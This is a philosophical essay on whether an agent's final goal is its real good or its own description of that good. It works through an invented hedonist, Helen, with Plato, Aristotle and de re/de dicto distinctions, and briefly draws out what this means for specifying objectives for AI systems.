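# Whether an agent's final goal is its real good or its own description of that good, and what this means for specified objectives

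## What is the question, and what is Helen's case?

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake and the reason it pursues other things. People often name happiness, or what they take happiness to be, as their final goal, and they can be wrong about what happiness is. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have asked whether such people are pursuing what is in fact good for them or what they would describe if asked.

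Helen, an invented character, thinks that happiness is pleasure and says that her final goal is to maximise pleasure. She left medical training because she didn't think it was worth years of night shifts, she keeps the friends who amuse her, and she chooses between plans by picking the one that promises more enjoyment. She is good at this and gets a great deal of pleasure. Suppose, though, that happiness is something else, such as doing worthwhile things well over the course of a life, and that Helen does little of it. Is her final goal pleasure or happiness? If it is pleasure, she has been achieving it for years, but if it is happiness, she has been missing it despite pursuing it sincerely and with some skill.

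Helen's mistake has to be about happiness, not about the word "happiness". If she simply used the word to mean pleasant feeling, she would be right by definition and there would be no puzzle. This is easy to overlook because English speakers often think of happiness as a feeling, as *Philosophy at the Gymnasium*, an introduction to Greek ethics, points out, whereas Aristotle had a separate word for the feeling, *hēdonē* (pleasure). Austin, in *Pleasure and Happiness*, distinguishes feeling happy, which a drug can bring about, from being happy, which is an assessment of someone's total condition over a stretch of time. Clinical uses of the word aside, she thinks it absurd to call a man happy when he denies it, and equally absurd to treat his own word as enough to establish that he is happy. Helen's case needs only the second point, since it implies that a person can sincerely call herself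 happy and be wrong.

Helen's position combines two beliefs that John Stuart Mill also held. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, notes that Mill divides his "theory of life" into a claim about value, that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and an analysis, that happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain. A person can accept the claim about value and reject the analysis. When Helen says her goal is pleasure, she is drawing a conclusion from both beliefs. If the analysis is false, she is left with a belief about the worth of happiness that no longer gives her any special reason to pursue pleasure. Concluding that happiness was therefore her goal all along would require a further argument.

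Someone who agrees with Mill that happiness is pleasure can suppose instead that Helen believes happiness is fame, and the same question comes up. The case assumes only that Helen wants pleasure because she takes it to be happiness, which is much easier to defend than the doctrine that everything anyone does is ultimately for the sake of happiness.

### Final goals and eudaimonia

Final goals contrast with instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as means to something else. The usual way to tell them apart is to keep asking why. In an example from *Philosophy at the Gymnasium*, someone buys walnuts for breakfast, eats breakfast for energy, and wants energy to do well at school. The chain continues through a good job and money until the only answer left is "just because". Writers on artificial intelligence use the same terms. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the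 Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) defines the final goals of an AGI, a machine with general intelligence, as those it values in their own right. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, describes the standard picture in that literature, in which a rational agent has one well-defined goal, the vision of a particular state of affairs, and picks its actions to bring that state about. Helen doesn't fit this picture well, because it is unclear which state of affairs is her goal.

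Asking Helen why she swims does not settle the question either. She swims because she enjoys it, and if asked why she wants enjoyment, she answers, "because that is what happiness is". She means that pleasure and happiness are one thing, not that pleasure leads to happiness the way breakfast leads to energy. The essay *Happiness* observes that nobody can answer the question "Why do you want to be happy?", so the chain of reasons certainly stops at happiness. The two sides would disagree about whether Helen's chain had already stopped at pleasure.

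Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* starts from the thought that every art, inquiry, action and choice aims at some good. In Book I, chapter 4, he asks what the highest good achievable by action is, and finds that nearly everyone calls it *eudaimonia*, which translators usually render as "happiness" and sometimes as "flourishing". His contemporaries equated it with living well and doing well, but disagreed about what it consists in. Most people, in the translation headed *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*, think it is "some plain and obvious thing, like pleasure, wealth, or having a good reputation", while the wise give a different answer. In another version, *Men agree that the good is happiness*, the same man is often "of different minds at different times". That remark leans a little towards one answer about Helen, because Aristotle describes the man as changing his opinion about the same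 object rather than swapping one goal for another.

Chapter 7 sets two conditions for *eudaimonia*. It must be complete (the Greek *teleion* also allows "final"), meaning that people pursue it for its own sake, pursue other things for its sake, and never pursue it for the sake of anything else. It must also be self-sufficient, meaning that a life with it needs nothing further. Pleasure looks like a weak candidate on the first condition if Aristotle is right that people choose pleasure, honour, understanding and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of *eudaimonia*. But the two conditions describe only the role *eudaimonia* plays in a person's choices and leave open what fills that role. *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man* describes the concept as that of a fully satisfactory life, "whatever it may be", which is the point of all choices. Helen could accept that description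 and still say that *eudaimonia* is pleasure.

Aristotle's answer is that happiness is doing characteristically human activities, those that involve reason, and doing them well over a life. Scholars disagree about how much else he meant to include, and the disagreement affects how large Helen's error is. On a narrow reading, one supreme thing is the end and everything else is a means to it, so if that thing is not pleasure, Helen has the wrong target altogether. On a wider reading, happiness is a whole with several worthwhile parts. Pleasure can be one of them, and Helen has mistaken a part for the whole. *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* finds both conceptions mixed together in the text, and describes the inclusive one as the orderly and harmonious gratification of a person's desires. If happiness were that, the gap between what Helen wants and what is good for her would be narrower,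 since her good would consist in satisfying her desires harmoniously. Her case shows the gap most clearly if she could satisfy most of her desires and still miss happiness.

### Two readings of "Helen wants happiness"

Philosophers distinguish two ways of wanting something, *de dicto* (roughly, "about what is said") and *de re* ("about the thing"). Suppose Ana wants to sit next to the guest of honour at a dinner. If her desire is *de dicto*, she wants to sit beside whoever the guest of honour is. She may not know who that is, and if the hosts honour someone else at the last minute, the seat she wants is now the one beside that person. If her desire is *de re*, she wants to sit beside a particular man, Marcus, who happens to be the guest of honour. She may not know about the honour, and she would still want to sit beside him if it went to someone else.

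"Helen wants happiness" is ambiguous in the same way. Read *de dicto*, it means that she wants to have whatever happiness is. Read *de re*, it means that she wants the particular thing that is in fact happiness, whether or not she would call it that. If happiness is doing worthwhile things well, the *de re* reading is true only if she wants to do worthwhile things well. Judging by how she lives, she hardly wants to, but the *de dicto* reading can still be true of her.

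Ana can make Helen's kind of mistake. She wants the seat beside the guest of honour, whoever that is, believes it is Marcus, and settles in next to him while the real guest of honour, Ruth, sits at the far end of the table. Did she get the seat she wanted? It is tempting to say no. Yet she did want that chair, the one by Marcus, and she is sitting in it. Pleasure is Helen's chair by Marcus. (The parallel is not perfect. Hosts can move an honour from one guest to another, but on Aristotle's view nobody gets to decide what happiness consists in.)

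Thomas Aquinas drew a similar distinction in the thirteenth century. According to *That Restless Immobility*, he held that everyone agrees on "the aspect of last end", since all desire their own fulfilment, but that people disagree about what realises it, with some desiring riches, some pleasure and others something else. In the later vocabulary, everyone wants happiness *de dicto*, but people disagree about which thing to want because of it.

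Austin raises a doubt about how much the *de dicto* reading attributes to anyone. "Everybody wants to be happy" sounds to her more like a necessary truth than a fact about people, and she suspects that happiness is safe to want only because it is too unspecific to be significant as an object of wanting. If she is right, saying that Helen wants "whatever happiness is" attributes almost nothing to her. But Austin's own comparison with health suggests a reply. She says that hardly anyone can define health, yet a man with jaundice or tuberculosis does not have it. Someone who wants to be healthy therefore wants something definite enough to lack and to be wrong about. A vague description can still have a definite object, just as "the guest of honour" refers to a particular person before Ana has met anybody.

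### Three accounts of her goal

There are three main ways to answer the question about Helen. Their names here are working labels, which the literature does not use as names of schools.

On the real-good account, an agent's final goal is its real good, even when the agent is wrong about what that good is. So Helen's final goal is happiness, though she falsely believes that happiness is pleasure.

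On the descriptivist account, an agent's final goal is whatever fits the description under which the agent pursues it. Helen pursues pleasure as pleasure, so pleasure is her final goal. If she gets it and it doesn't make her happy, she has still achieved her final goal.

On the separationist account, an agent's final goals are distinct from its own good, and neither determines the other. Helen's final goal may well be pleasure, but discovering what is good for her would not be evidence for or against that.

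The descriptivist and the separationist will usually agree about Helen, and one person can hold both views because they address different concerns. The descriptivist explains how to find out what someone's goal is, and the separationist denies that the person's welfare has a special role in how we find out. The real-good account conflicts with both. It is the older view, with a history that runs through Aristotle's discussion of wish. It also has the stranger consequence that Helen can be wrong about her own final goal even after thinking hard about it and reporting it honestly.

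Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, describe a case much like Helen's. Their Ebenezer is obsessed with money, neglects his relationships and other interests for it, and is entirely consistent in preferring it. On the model of agency that economists use, in which a person's objectives are simply her coherent preferences, Ebenezer's objective is money. On the model that Sparks and Wright draw from Aristotle, his true objective is "the virtue of wealth, not money", meaning the right amount, handled in the right way and compatible with the other ends that make up a good life. Unlike Helen, Ebenezer as they describe him just prefers money, so an observer who says he is really after something better has to supply the standard for him. Helen wants pleasure because she takes it to be happiness, so the real-good account can appeal to something she already thinks. One could therefore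 accept the account for Helen but balk at it for Ebenezer.

All three accounts assume that Helen has a final goal that she can be right or wrong about. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* denies that rational people in general have such goals, arguing that their actions are rational because they fit into practices, not because they aim at a final goal. That may be true of many people, but it is harder to claim about Helen, who has picked one aim and organised everything else around it.

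The answer matters to anyone who writes down an objective for another agent to pursue. Sparks and Wright begin with the "specification problem", the difficulty of stating a machine's objective in a way that anticipates everything that could go wrong. They quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Suppose Helen instructs a very capable assistant, human or artificial, to maximise her pleasure, and it does so flawlessly. If the descriptivist is right, she has no complaint, because the specified objective and her goal were the same. If the real-good account is right, the assistant has done everything she asked but has not brought about what she wanted. The separationist will say that she got her goal, even if this perhaps harmed her good, and that whether an assistant ought to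 look after her good as well is a separate question. Better drafting would not have helped, because Helen would have approved every word of the instruction if the assistant had read it back to her before starting.

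## Why think that Helen wants happiness rather than pleasure?

Suppose someone convinces Helen that happiness is not pleasure. She would presumably stop organising her life around pleasure, start looking for whatever she now took happiness to be, and say that she had been making a mistake. It is hard to see why she would do any of this if pleasure had been her final goal. The argument can be set out in steps:

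1. Helen organises her life around pleasure because she believes that happiness consists in pleasure.
2. That belief can be false.
3. If she came to think it false, she would change course, and she would call this correcting a mistake, not swapping one goal for another.
4. If someone would change course in this way, then what she was after all along is the thing she had the mistaken belief about.
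5. So what Helen was after all along was happiness.

Premise 4 sounds like a truism and is easy to leave out, but the argument isn't valid without it.

Helen's answer about swimming showed that she does not treat pleasure as a means to happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) defines a "realizer" desire as a desire for something that would count as an instance of what one wants for its own sake. In its example, a person woken by a drunk in the street wants to keep himself from yelling because he wants to be civil. Keeping quiet is a way of being civil, not a means to being civil later. If Helen is right about happiness, her desire for pleasure is a realizer desire.

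Helen can simply like pleasure, as other people do, and also have made it the policy of her life because of a theory. Similarly, a father can want his daughter to do well both for her own sake and because he would lose sleep if she did badly. Premise 1 is about Helen's policy, so it doesn't require her to think about happiness every time she reaches for a slice of cake. A psychological hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake and that this desire is innate, would say that Helen would have pursued pleasure whatever she believed. This contradicts a stipulation of the case, so the psychological hedonist should reject the case itself and not just the argument.

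Premise 2 requires only that Helen's sincerity does not guarantee that she is right to think happiness is pleasure. If Mill was right that it is, then her belief is true, and perhaps it could not have been false, since what happiness consists in doesn't seem to vary from one situation to another. Austin gives some reasons to think she is wrong. Happiness, unlike pleasure, cannot be momentary. A martyr may perhaps find happiness in going to the stake, but unless he is a masochist he will find no pleasure in burning. Austin allows that a capacity for enjoyment may be necessary for happiness, but she denies that it is sufficient, because it matters what a person enjoys. A hedonist will dispute all this, but premise 2 holds as long as he needs arguments to do so and cannot simply appeal to Helen's sincerity.

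Premise 3 combines a prediction about what Helen would do with a claim about how she would describe it. The behaviour alone proves little, since someone who got bored with pleasure and took up medicine would behave the same way. Her description is better evidence, but people are not very reliable about their own pasts. Converts, for example, often describe their old life as a confused search for what they have just found.

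A rival explanation of the change is that Helen acquires a new desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Smith holds that people can acquire new intrinsic desires by reasoning. For example, my belief that I would want to give money to poor countries if I were rational tends to make me want to give it. Perhaps Helen comes to believe that a rational person would want to do worthwhile things well, and so begins to want that. On this explanation, no single desire lasts through the change. She could still truthfully say that she had been mistaken, just as a man who gives up meat on moral grounds says that he was wrong to eat it without meaning that he had secretly wanted to spare the animals all along.

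The best reply is that Helen's discovery differs in kind from his. He found out that something he had not cared about matters, whereas she has found out only that pleasure isn't happiness, which wouldn't move her unless she already cared about happiness. If she needs a further argument that happiness is worth having, Smith's explanation fits her well. But if the discovery alone is enough to change what she pursues, the simplest explanation is that she already wanted happiness. Premise 3 therefore supports the argument much better if we take it in the stronger sense, that the discovery alone is enough.

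Even if something lasted through the change, one could disagree about what it was. On the inclusive conception in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, pursuing happiness is roughly following a plan for satisfying one's most important desires. If Helen's desire for happiness is only a desire for such a plan to succeed, then she has changed her plan, and doing worthwhile things well was not part of her goal until she began to want it. Premise 4 supports the real-good account only if the nature of the happiness Helen wants does not depend on what she happens to desire.

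### Three kinds of error

The comparison with health helps separate Helen's mistake from others that resemble it. Paul wants to be healthy and takes a tonic for his anaemia, but the tonic does nothing. He is wrong about the means. Leo also wants to be healthy, and he thinks that health consists in being lean. He diets strictly and becomes lean but badly malnourished. His methods worked, but he was wrong about what his goal consists in. Joan used to look after her health and now prefers to win races, knowing that the training will ruin her knees. She may be unwise, but she has changed her goal rather than made a mistake about health.

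One way to tell these people apart is to ask what each of them needs to learn. Paul needs to learn that the tonic is useless. Leo's diet works, but he needs a better idea of what health is. Joan already knows anything we could tell her about health. Helen is like Leo, because she needs a better idea of what happiness is.

Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, discusses a simpler mistake, which she takes from Santas. A man at dinner wants pepper but reaches for the salt shaker by mistake. Pepper is the "intended object" of his action and the salt shaker is the "actual object", and an onlooker may feel entitled to tell him that he doesn't really want that. Barney puts this at the trivial end of a range of mistakes, with Plato's tyrants, who take power to be good for them, at the other end. Helen comes somewhere in between. The diner will discover his mistake as soon as he tastes the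 soup, whereas Helen's pleasures are just as pleasant as she expected, so getting them gives her no hint that anything is wrong.

The most familiar complaint about the pursuit of pleasure is that it is self-defeating. Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, traces the classic statement of this paradox to Joseph Butler in 1726. Butler thought that people who desire only their own happiness will get no enjoyment. C. D. Broad agreed that the most wretched lives belong to people with nothing to do but scheme for their own happiness, and Mill reported in his autobiography that he had the problem himself during a depression. As Dietz reconstructs it, Butler's explanation is that pleasure has to do with satisfying desires. Someone who enjoys hiking wants to hike, and her enjoyment depends on that desire. If pleasure were the only thing she wanted for its own sake, she would have no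 other desires whose satisfaction could please her.

The paradox of hedonism doesn't show that Helen's real goal is something other than pleasure. Suppose she stops enjoying things, reads Butler, joins a choir and learns to care about the singing, and her enjoyment returns. She has corrected a mistake about means, like Paul's, and can still believe that happiness is pleasure. Hedonists can accept this because, as Dietz points out, they claim that pleasure is what is intrinsically desirable, not that people ought to devote themselves to it. Helen, as the example describes her, already gets a great deal of pleasure, so if Butler is right, she must care about swimming or her friends for their own sakes more than she says.

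If Dietz is right, the paradox casts doubt on hedonism itself, and not just on Helen's methods. He assumes that rational people don't desire something for its own sake if they believe it isn't desirable for its own sake. Rational people who believe that only pleasure is desirable for its own sake will therefore desire only pleasure in that way, and by the paradox they will get much less pleasure than they could have. Dietz adds an "acceptability requirement", on which, other things equal, we should reject a theory of what is desirable if accepting it would significantly prevent rational people from getting the things it recommends.

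The acceptability requirement is the weak point in Dietz's objection. Consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of actions depends on their consequences, face a parallel objection, and many have replied that a theory can be true even if believing it would be a bad idea. A hedonist can give the same reply. Dietz's target is also narrower than Helen's view, since it combines hedonism about well-being with the claim that only well-being is intrinsically desirable, and he concedes that some sophisticated forms of hedonism escape his objection. Even if the objection succeeds, a person who fails to get pleasure by aiming at it has made a mistake about means. The objection would give her a separate reason to think that she is also wrong about what happiness consists in.

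### Three Helens

The argument depends on what Helen would do if she changed her mind about happiness, and she could respond in more than one way.

Imagine that at forty Helen reads about a machine that would give her the experience of a rich and fulfilling life. If hedonism is true, a life in the machine might be just as good for her as actually living that way. She can't believe that, so she decides that happiness must be something other than pleasure and goes back to finish her medical training. "I was wrong about happiness," she says, and she regards her years of enjoyment as years in which she failed to get what she wanted. The argument is strongest for this version of Helen. A lasting desire for happiness explains why the thought experiment moved her, and why she doesn't think she achieved one goal and then picked another. It would be a stretch to add that she had wanted to be a doctor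 throughout her thirties, since she would have turned down a place at a hospital then.

A more stubborn Helen might read about the same machine, agree that happiness is not pleasure, and carry on exactly as before. "In that case I don't much care about happiness," she says. Her final goal is now pleasure, but we can't tell from her reply whether it always was. She may never have cared about happiness and only used the word to make her tastes sound respectable, in which case premise 1 was false of her from the start. Or she may have wanted happiness at twenty and, through years of habit, come to want pleasure whether or not it is happiness. Premise 1 would then have been true of her until she changed her goal, as Joan did.

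Someone who thinks that everybody's final goal is their real good has to explain the stubborn Helen away. He might insist that she hasn't really taken the argument in. People do sometimes agree with things they haven't absorbed, but if his only test is whether she changes course, nothing she does could count as evidence against him. Nor does she seem irrational. She can think that pleasure is worth having for its own sake while admitting that it isn't happiness, so she satisfies the principle about rational desire that Dietz relies on. The argument therefore doesn't establish the real-good account for every agent, but only something about people who, unlike her, would be moved by learning what happiness is.

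The last Helen never hears any of this. She dies at eighty, after a great deal of pleasure, still believing what she believed at twenty. She could still have wanted happiness all that time. Philosophers distinguish occurrent desires, which are playing some part in a person's mind at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora notices a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's kitchen counter partly because she has a standing desire to know what tea is available. Similarly, a standing desire for happiness could explain why Helen chose a life of pleasure. Some philosophers think that standing desires are just dispositions to form desires. If they are right, this Helen had a disposition to form a desire for happiness, but nothing ever triggered it.

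But Helen's life might match the stubborn Helen's in every detail until somebody raises the subject. They differ only in what they would have done then, and that may depend on who raises it. A patient friend might have got her to think again where a sanctimonious one got a shrug. So it seems better to treat her readiness to revise as evidence of what she wants, not as what her wanting consists in. Nobody ever gathered that evidence in her case. If premise 1 is true of her and premise 4 is right, she missed her final goal for sixty years without anyone, including her, noticing. This is less strange than it sounds, because a man who wants to be healthy but has an undetected illness is in much the same position.

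### From "whatever happiness is" to what happiness is

If Helen is ready to revise, that is good evidence that she wants happiness *de dicto*, meaning that she wants whatever happiness is. The hardest step in the argument is a further claim made by the most ambitious version of the real-good account, that if happiness is in fact doing worthwhile things well, then doing worthwhile things well has been her final goal all along.

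Graff separates the two readings of such a report by where the description stands, inside the account of what the person wants or outside it. For Helen this gives:

- *De dicto*: Helen wants it to be the case that she has the thing that is happiness.
- *De re*: The thing that is happiness is such that Helen wants to have it.

Even if Helen wants happiness in the *de dicto* sense, and happiness is doing worthwhile things well, it does not follow that she wants to do worthwhile things well. Two terms for the same thing cannot always be substituted for each other in reports of what people believe or want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* illustrates this with an example from W. V. Quine. Ralph sees a man in a trench coat sneaking around at night and believes that he is a spy. Ralph does not realize that the man is Ortcutt, the mayor, whom he knows as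 a pillar of the town. It seems true that Ralph believes the man in the trench coat is a spy, and false that he believes the mayor is a spy. Desire works in the same way. Ralph may want the police to arrest the man in the trench coat, but he would be horrified if they arrested the mayor.

If Helen wants whatever happiness is, and happiness is doing worthwhile things well, then doing worthwhile things well would satisfy her desire and pleasure would not. So the *de dicto* conclusion is enough to show, without making the substitution, that she has missed her final goal. But it doesn't show that what she missed was itself her goal, either under the description "doing worthwhile things well" or under no description at all.

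The argument needs a further premise to show this: *if a person wants whatever is F, and a certain thing is in fact F, then she wants that thing, even if she would not recognise it as F.* What could justify this premise for final goals in particular is a separate question, but Baker, Chisholm and Sosa have defended a corresponding claim about belief. They hold that a term that picks out something real can always be moved from inside a belief report to outside it. Their view would give us the premise if it were extended to desire.

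David Kaplan rejected the claim about belief. Suppose Ralph reasons that there are finitely many spies, no two exactly the same height, and concludes that the shortest spy is a spy. Kaplan denied that this gives Ralph a belief about any particular person. For that, Ralph would also need a sufficiently vivid way of thinking about the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with Sally, who believes on purely general grounds that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. The person is Bill, but it seems wrong to say that Sally has a belief about him. Brenda, who has watched from her hotel window as Bill enjoyed himself, does have a belief about him.

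Helen's position is closer to Ralph's than to Sally's. Sally has a description of her good but no acquaintance with it, whereas Helen started medical training, so she has met at least some worthwhile activity, and she turned it down. She knows the same thing in two ways, and wants it as "whatever happiness is" but not as years of night shifts. Even if a demanding test like Kaplan's allowed us to say that she wants it, we would be equally entitled to say that she has come across it and does not want it.

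Another argument treats "happiness" as a name rather than a description. According to naive Russellianism, a name contributes only the thing it names to a report of someone's belief, so replacing it with another name for the same thing can't make a true report false. If "happiness" simply names the activity of doing worthwhile things well, then "Helen wants happiness" reports a desire for that activity, and no further premise is needed. But the same reasoning implies that when Helen says happiness is pleasure, she believes that doing worthwhile things well is pleasure, which she would immediately deny. Naive Russellians accept similar consequences in other cases, but people who aren't already convinced of the theory may reasonably take this one as a reason to treat "happiness" as a description.

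Readers of Plato divide over a similar question. Barney describes Terry Penner as the leading defender of a literal reading of Plato's claim that people desire what is really good, and someone who accepted the claim on that reading would probably grant the further premise. Barney herself reads Plato more modestly, as claiming that in desiring things we do our best to track what is valuable independently of us. This fits the Helen who revises, and it requires only the *de dicto* desire. *Everyone Desires the Good* (2017) attributes to Socrates the view that what a person desires must both be good and appear good to her, which would block the step altogether. On this view, Helen doesn't desire to do worthwhile things well, because doing them well doesn't appear good to her. If the pleasure she pursues isn't really good, she doesn't desire that either, so she is wrong about what she wants, and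 neither "pleasure" nor "worthwhile activity" would be a correct description of it.

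## Did Plato and Aristotle think we want the real good?

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates tells Polus, a young admirer of the orator Gorgias, that orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone in their cities. Polus objects that tyrants can kill, banish or rob anyone they like. Socrates answers that they do whatever they think best but almost nothing they want to do, which Polus calls a monstrous thing to say.

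Socrates argues that people who take unpleasant medicine on a doctor's orders want to be healthy, not to take the medicine. Merchants who go to sea want wealth, not the danger and trouble of the voyage. He concludes that anyone who does one thing for the sake of another wants the second thing, not the first. He counts killing and banishing people, like walking and sailing, as neither good nor bad in themselves, and says people do them because they expect some good to result. So a tyrant wants to kill a rival only if killing him is beneficial. If the tyrant kills him thinking it will be better for himself, and it is really worse, he does what he sees fit but not what he wants.

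On Socrates' account, the tyrant may be eager to kill, but he is eager because he wrongly expects to benefit. Socrates also changes his claim slightly. He first says that nobody wants the medicine at all, but later allows that people do want to kill when killing benefits them. The second version is more plausible, and it is enough for his conclusion.

Even if the argument works for tyrants, it doesn't yet apply to Helen. A tyrant who kills a rival and ends up worse off has chosen a bad means, as Paul did with his tonic. Helen pursues pleasure for its own sake, so the principle about medicine and voyages gives us no reason to deny that she wants it.

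Polus himself brings up a better parallel, Archelaus, who became king of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old brother. Polus thinks Archelaus is obviously happy, and jokes that he must have failed to notice how wretched he had become. Socrates thinks that any unjust man is wretched, whether he notices or not, so Archelaus is wretched if he is unjust. Like the Helen who dies at eighty, Archelaus has what he thinks makes a good life. But to conclude that he lacks what he *wants*, Socrates needs the further claim that everyone wants to be really happy, and not just to have what they take happiness to be.

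Plato comes closest to that claim in the *Republic*, at 505d-e. Socrates says that many people would settle for things that only seem just or honourable, but nobody is satisfied with things that only seem good, and everyone looks for what is really good. He adds that every soul does everything it does for the sake of the good, and suspects that the good exists but can't grasp what it is. This fits Helen well, since she would presumably say no if we asked whether she would be content with something that merely seemed to be happiness. That is a reason to think she wants whatever happiness is, but it doesn't show that she wants to do worthwhile things well.

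Plato's *Meno* contains evidence on both sides (77b-78b). Meno says that some people desire bad things. When Socrates asks whether these people think the bad things are good or know that they are bad, Meno says he thinks there are people of both kinds. Socrates rejects the second kind because people who know a thing will harm them know that it will make them miserable, and nobody wishes to be miserable. He says that people of the first kind do not desire what is bad but what they supposed to be good, although it is in fact bad, so they really desire the good. The first half of that answer seems to make the bad thing the object of their desire, under a false description, while the second half makes the good the object.

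Terry Penner and Christopher Rowe think that in both the *Meno* and the *Gorgias*, people desire what is really good, whatever they believe is good. Helen's belief that happiness is pleasure would then explain what she does without determining what she wants. This reading fits the *Gorgias*, where Socrates tells Polus that tyrants don't want to do the things they do. It fits less well with the *Meno*, where people who are wrong about what is good do seem to desire something bad.

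On Barney's more modest reading, people's desires are attempts to track what is really valuable. The tyrant does desire the murder, but his desire fails by its own standard because the murder isn't worth having. This makes better sense of the *Meno*, but it weakens what Socrates says to Polus, from the claim that the tyrant doesn't do what he wants to the claim that he wants something not worth having. On this reading, Helen has wanted pleasure in a failed attempt to want what is good, rather than wanting worthwhile activity all along. The passage in the *Republic* is compatible with either reading.

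### Aristotle's dilemma about wish

Aristotle takes up the same question about wish (*boulēsis*) in *Nicomachean Ethics* III.4. Wish is the desire of the reasoning part of the soul, and it is directed at ends, not means. He reports that some people say wish is for the good, while others say it is for the apparent good, meaning whatever seems good to the person who wishes.

If wish is for the good, then a man who thinks the matter over and decides to steal can't have wished to steal, because stealing is bad, even though he would say that he did. Aristotle finds this consequence hard to accept. If wish is instead for the apparent good, the thief is easy to explain, because stealing seems good to him. But then nothing is by nature an object of wish. There is only what seems good to each person, and opposite things can seem good to different people. Henchey (2016) points out in *Happiness as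 a Natural and Ethical Goal in Aristotle* that Aristotle could have accepted this second consequence. He doesn't, which suggests that he thought it important for wish to have a natural object.

Aristotle's solution is that the object of wish is, without qualification and in truth, the good, but for each person it is the apparent good. A good person wishes for what is truly an object of wish, while a bad person may wish for anything at all. He compares this to the way truly wholesome things are wholesome for healthy bodies, while other things may be wholesome for sick ones. The same goes for what is bitter, sweet, hot or heavy. The good person judges each kind of thing correctly, and so is the standard and measure.

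The comparison with taste suits Helen better than the comparison with wholesome food. A medicine that would harm a healthy man may really be good for a sick one, but if Helen is wrong about pleasure, wishing for it doesn't make it good for her. Her mistake would be like that of someone with a fever who finds honey bitter, since we say that he is wrong about the honey. Aristotle takes the same view of enjoyment in Book X, where he says that things that please only people in a ruined condition are pleasant only to them, not really pleasant.

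Both descriptivists and defenders of the real-good account can cite this chapter in support, partly because Aristotle's Greek is ambiguous. The word translated "object of wish", *boulēton*, can mean either what people wish for or what is worth wishing for, much like the English word "desirable". A descriptivist can say that the good is worth wishing for, but that Helen actually wishes for pleasure, because pleasure seems good to her. A defender of the real-good account can say that everyone's wish aims at the good, and that the apparent good is only what each person takes the good to be.

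Aristotle's remarks about bad people favour the descriptivist. He singles out the good person as the one who wishes for the real good and says that a bad person may wish for anything, which would be odd if everyone wished for the real good. But if people wish for whatever seems good to them, the second side of the dilemma is right, and it is less clear why Aristotle should have worried about it. The descriptivist will answer that Aristotle wanted to keep a standard for criticising people's wishes, not to describe a wish that they all share.

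In the *Eudemian Ethics* (II.10), Aristotle writes that wish is by nature for the good, but that contrary to nature and through perversion it is also for the bad. Someone who wishes for the bad has therefore departed from the natural course, as an animal does when it develops abnormally in the womb. This supports the idea that wish has a natural direction, but Aristotle also concedes that when wish goes wrong, its object is something bad.

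### A desire that Helen doesn't know she has

Gösta Grönroos (2015) reads the *Eudemian* passage as evidence that everyone, including people who pursue something else, has a wish for the real human good, which for Aristotle is virtuous activity. On his interpretation, this wish is a basic desire that people are born with. It belongs to the reasoning part of the soul, but nobody arrives at it by reasoning. To act on it, a person also needs a conception of what the good is, and people get this wrong in many ways.

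If Grönroos is right, two things explain why Helen left her medical training. She looked for a good life because she wished for the human good, and she looked for it in pleasure because she believed that happiness is pleasure. She knows about the belief but not about the object of the wish, so she could be sincere and reflective and still be wrong about what she was after. This account would also avoid the difficulty of moving from "Helen wants whatever happiness is" to "Helen wants to do worthwhile things well", because she would have had the second desire from birth.

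A person could perhaps want something without having any idea of it, as newborn babies seem to. When a hungry baby sucks on a finger, it is natural to say that it wants milk, though it has no conception of milk. But the baby soon shows that the finger doesn't satisfy it. Helen is perfectly content with her pleasures, so her behaviour gives us much less reason to say that she wants something else.

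Aristotle also says things that seem to count against Grönroos. In *Nicomachean Ethics* V.9 he says that nobody wishes for what he does not think good, and he says much the same in *Rhetoric* I.10. If Helen does not think that years of difficult, worthwhile work are good, these passages seem to imply that she doesn't wish for them.

Grönroos's distinction between the wish and the conception that guides it offers a reply. Both passages are about wishes that people act on, or would act on if they didn't give in to temptation. In V.9, Aristotle discusses people who act against their own judgement. A person whose wish is specific enough to act on has already formed a view of what is good, so Aristotle naturally mentions that view. He can still think that a more basic desire lies behind that wish. The reply is consistent, but it requires Aristotle to use the word "wish" for both the basic desire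 and the more specific wishes it leads to, without warning the reader. The simpler interpretation of these two passages is that people wish for what they think is good.

Another difficulty is that Aristotle thinks hardly anyone achieves real happiness. Natural processes usually reach their ends, so it would be strange if nature gave everyone a desire that almost nobody satisfied. The distinction helps here too, because nature supplies the desire, but a correct conception of the good depends on upbringing and habit, which often go wrong. Aristotle similarly says in the *Politics* that everyone manifestly desires to live well, but some people lack the resources for it, and others have everything they need but look for it in the wrong way from the start. Henchey adds a comparison from Aristotle's biology, in which fish lay many eggs because most of them die. Each egg is still on its way to becoming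 a fish, because it will become one if nothing prevents it.

Henchey agrees with much of this but doesn't think there is any such desire. He argues that any desire we can recognise is for something as the person conceives of it. Grönroos needs a desire that has the right object before the person has any conception of it, and Henchey doubts that this has enough content to count as a separate desire. He proposes instead that the purpose of the *capacity* to wish is to aim at what is really good. When Helen wishes for pleasure, this capacity is working badly, like a plant that fails to grow leaves. She has no hidden wish for anything else, and her capacity doesn't need one to have a purpose, just as plants don't need desires to have goals.

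Henchey then makes a stronger claim than Aristotle's readers usually do, that real happiness explains everyone's voluntary behaviour as well as being a standard for judging it. Part of his evidence is that Aristotle says in *Nicomachean Ethics* I.12 that we all do everything else for the sake of happiness, not that we *ought* to. Henchey also argues from how Aristotle treats goals elsewhere. When a doctor pours out the wrong dose, Aristotle explains this as a failed attempt to heal. Similarly, if someone who can spell writes "freind", we understand it as a failed attempt to write "friend", but we wouldn't if someone who couldn't write made the same marks by chance. Henchey thinks Aristotle would likewise explain the life of someone like Helen as a failed attempt at real happiness.

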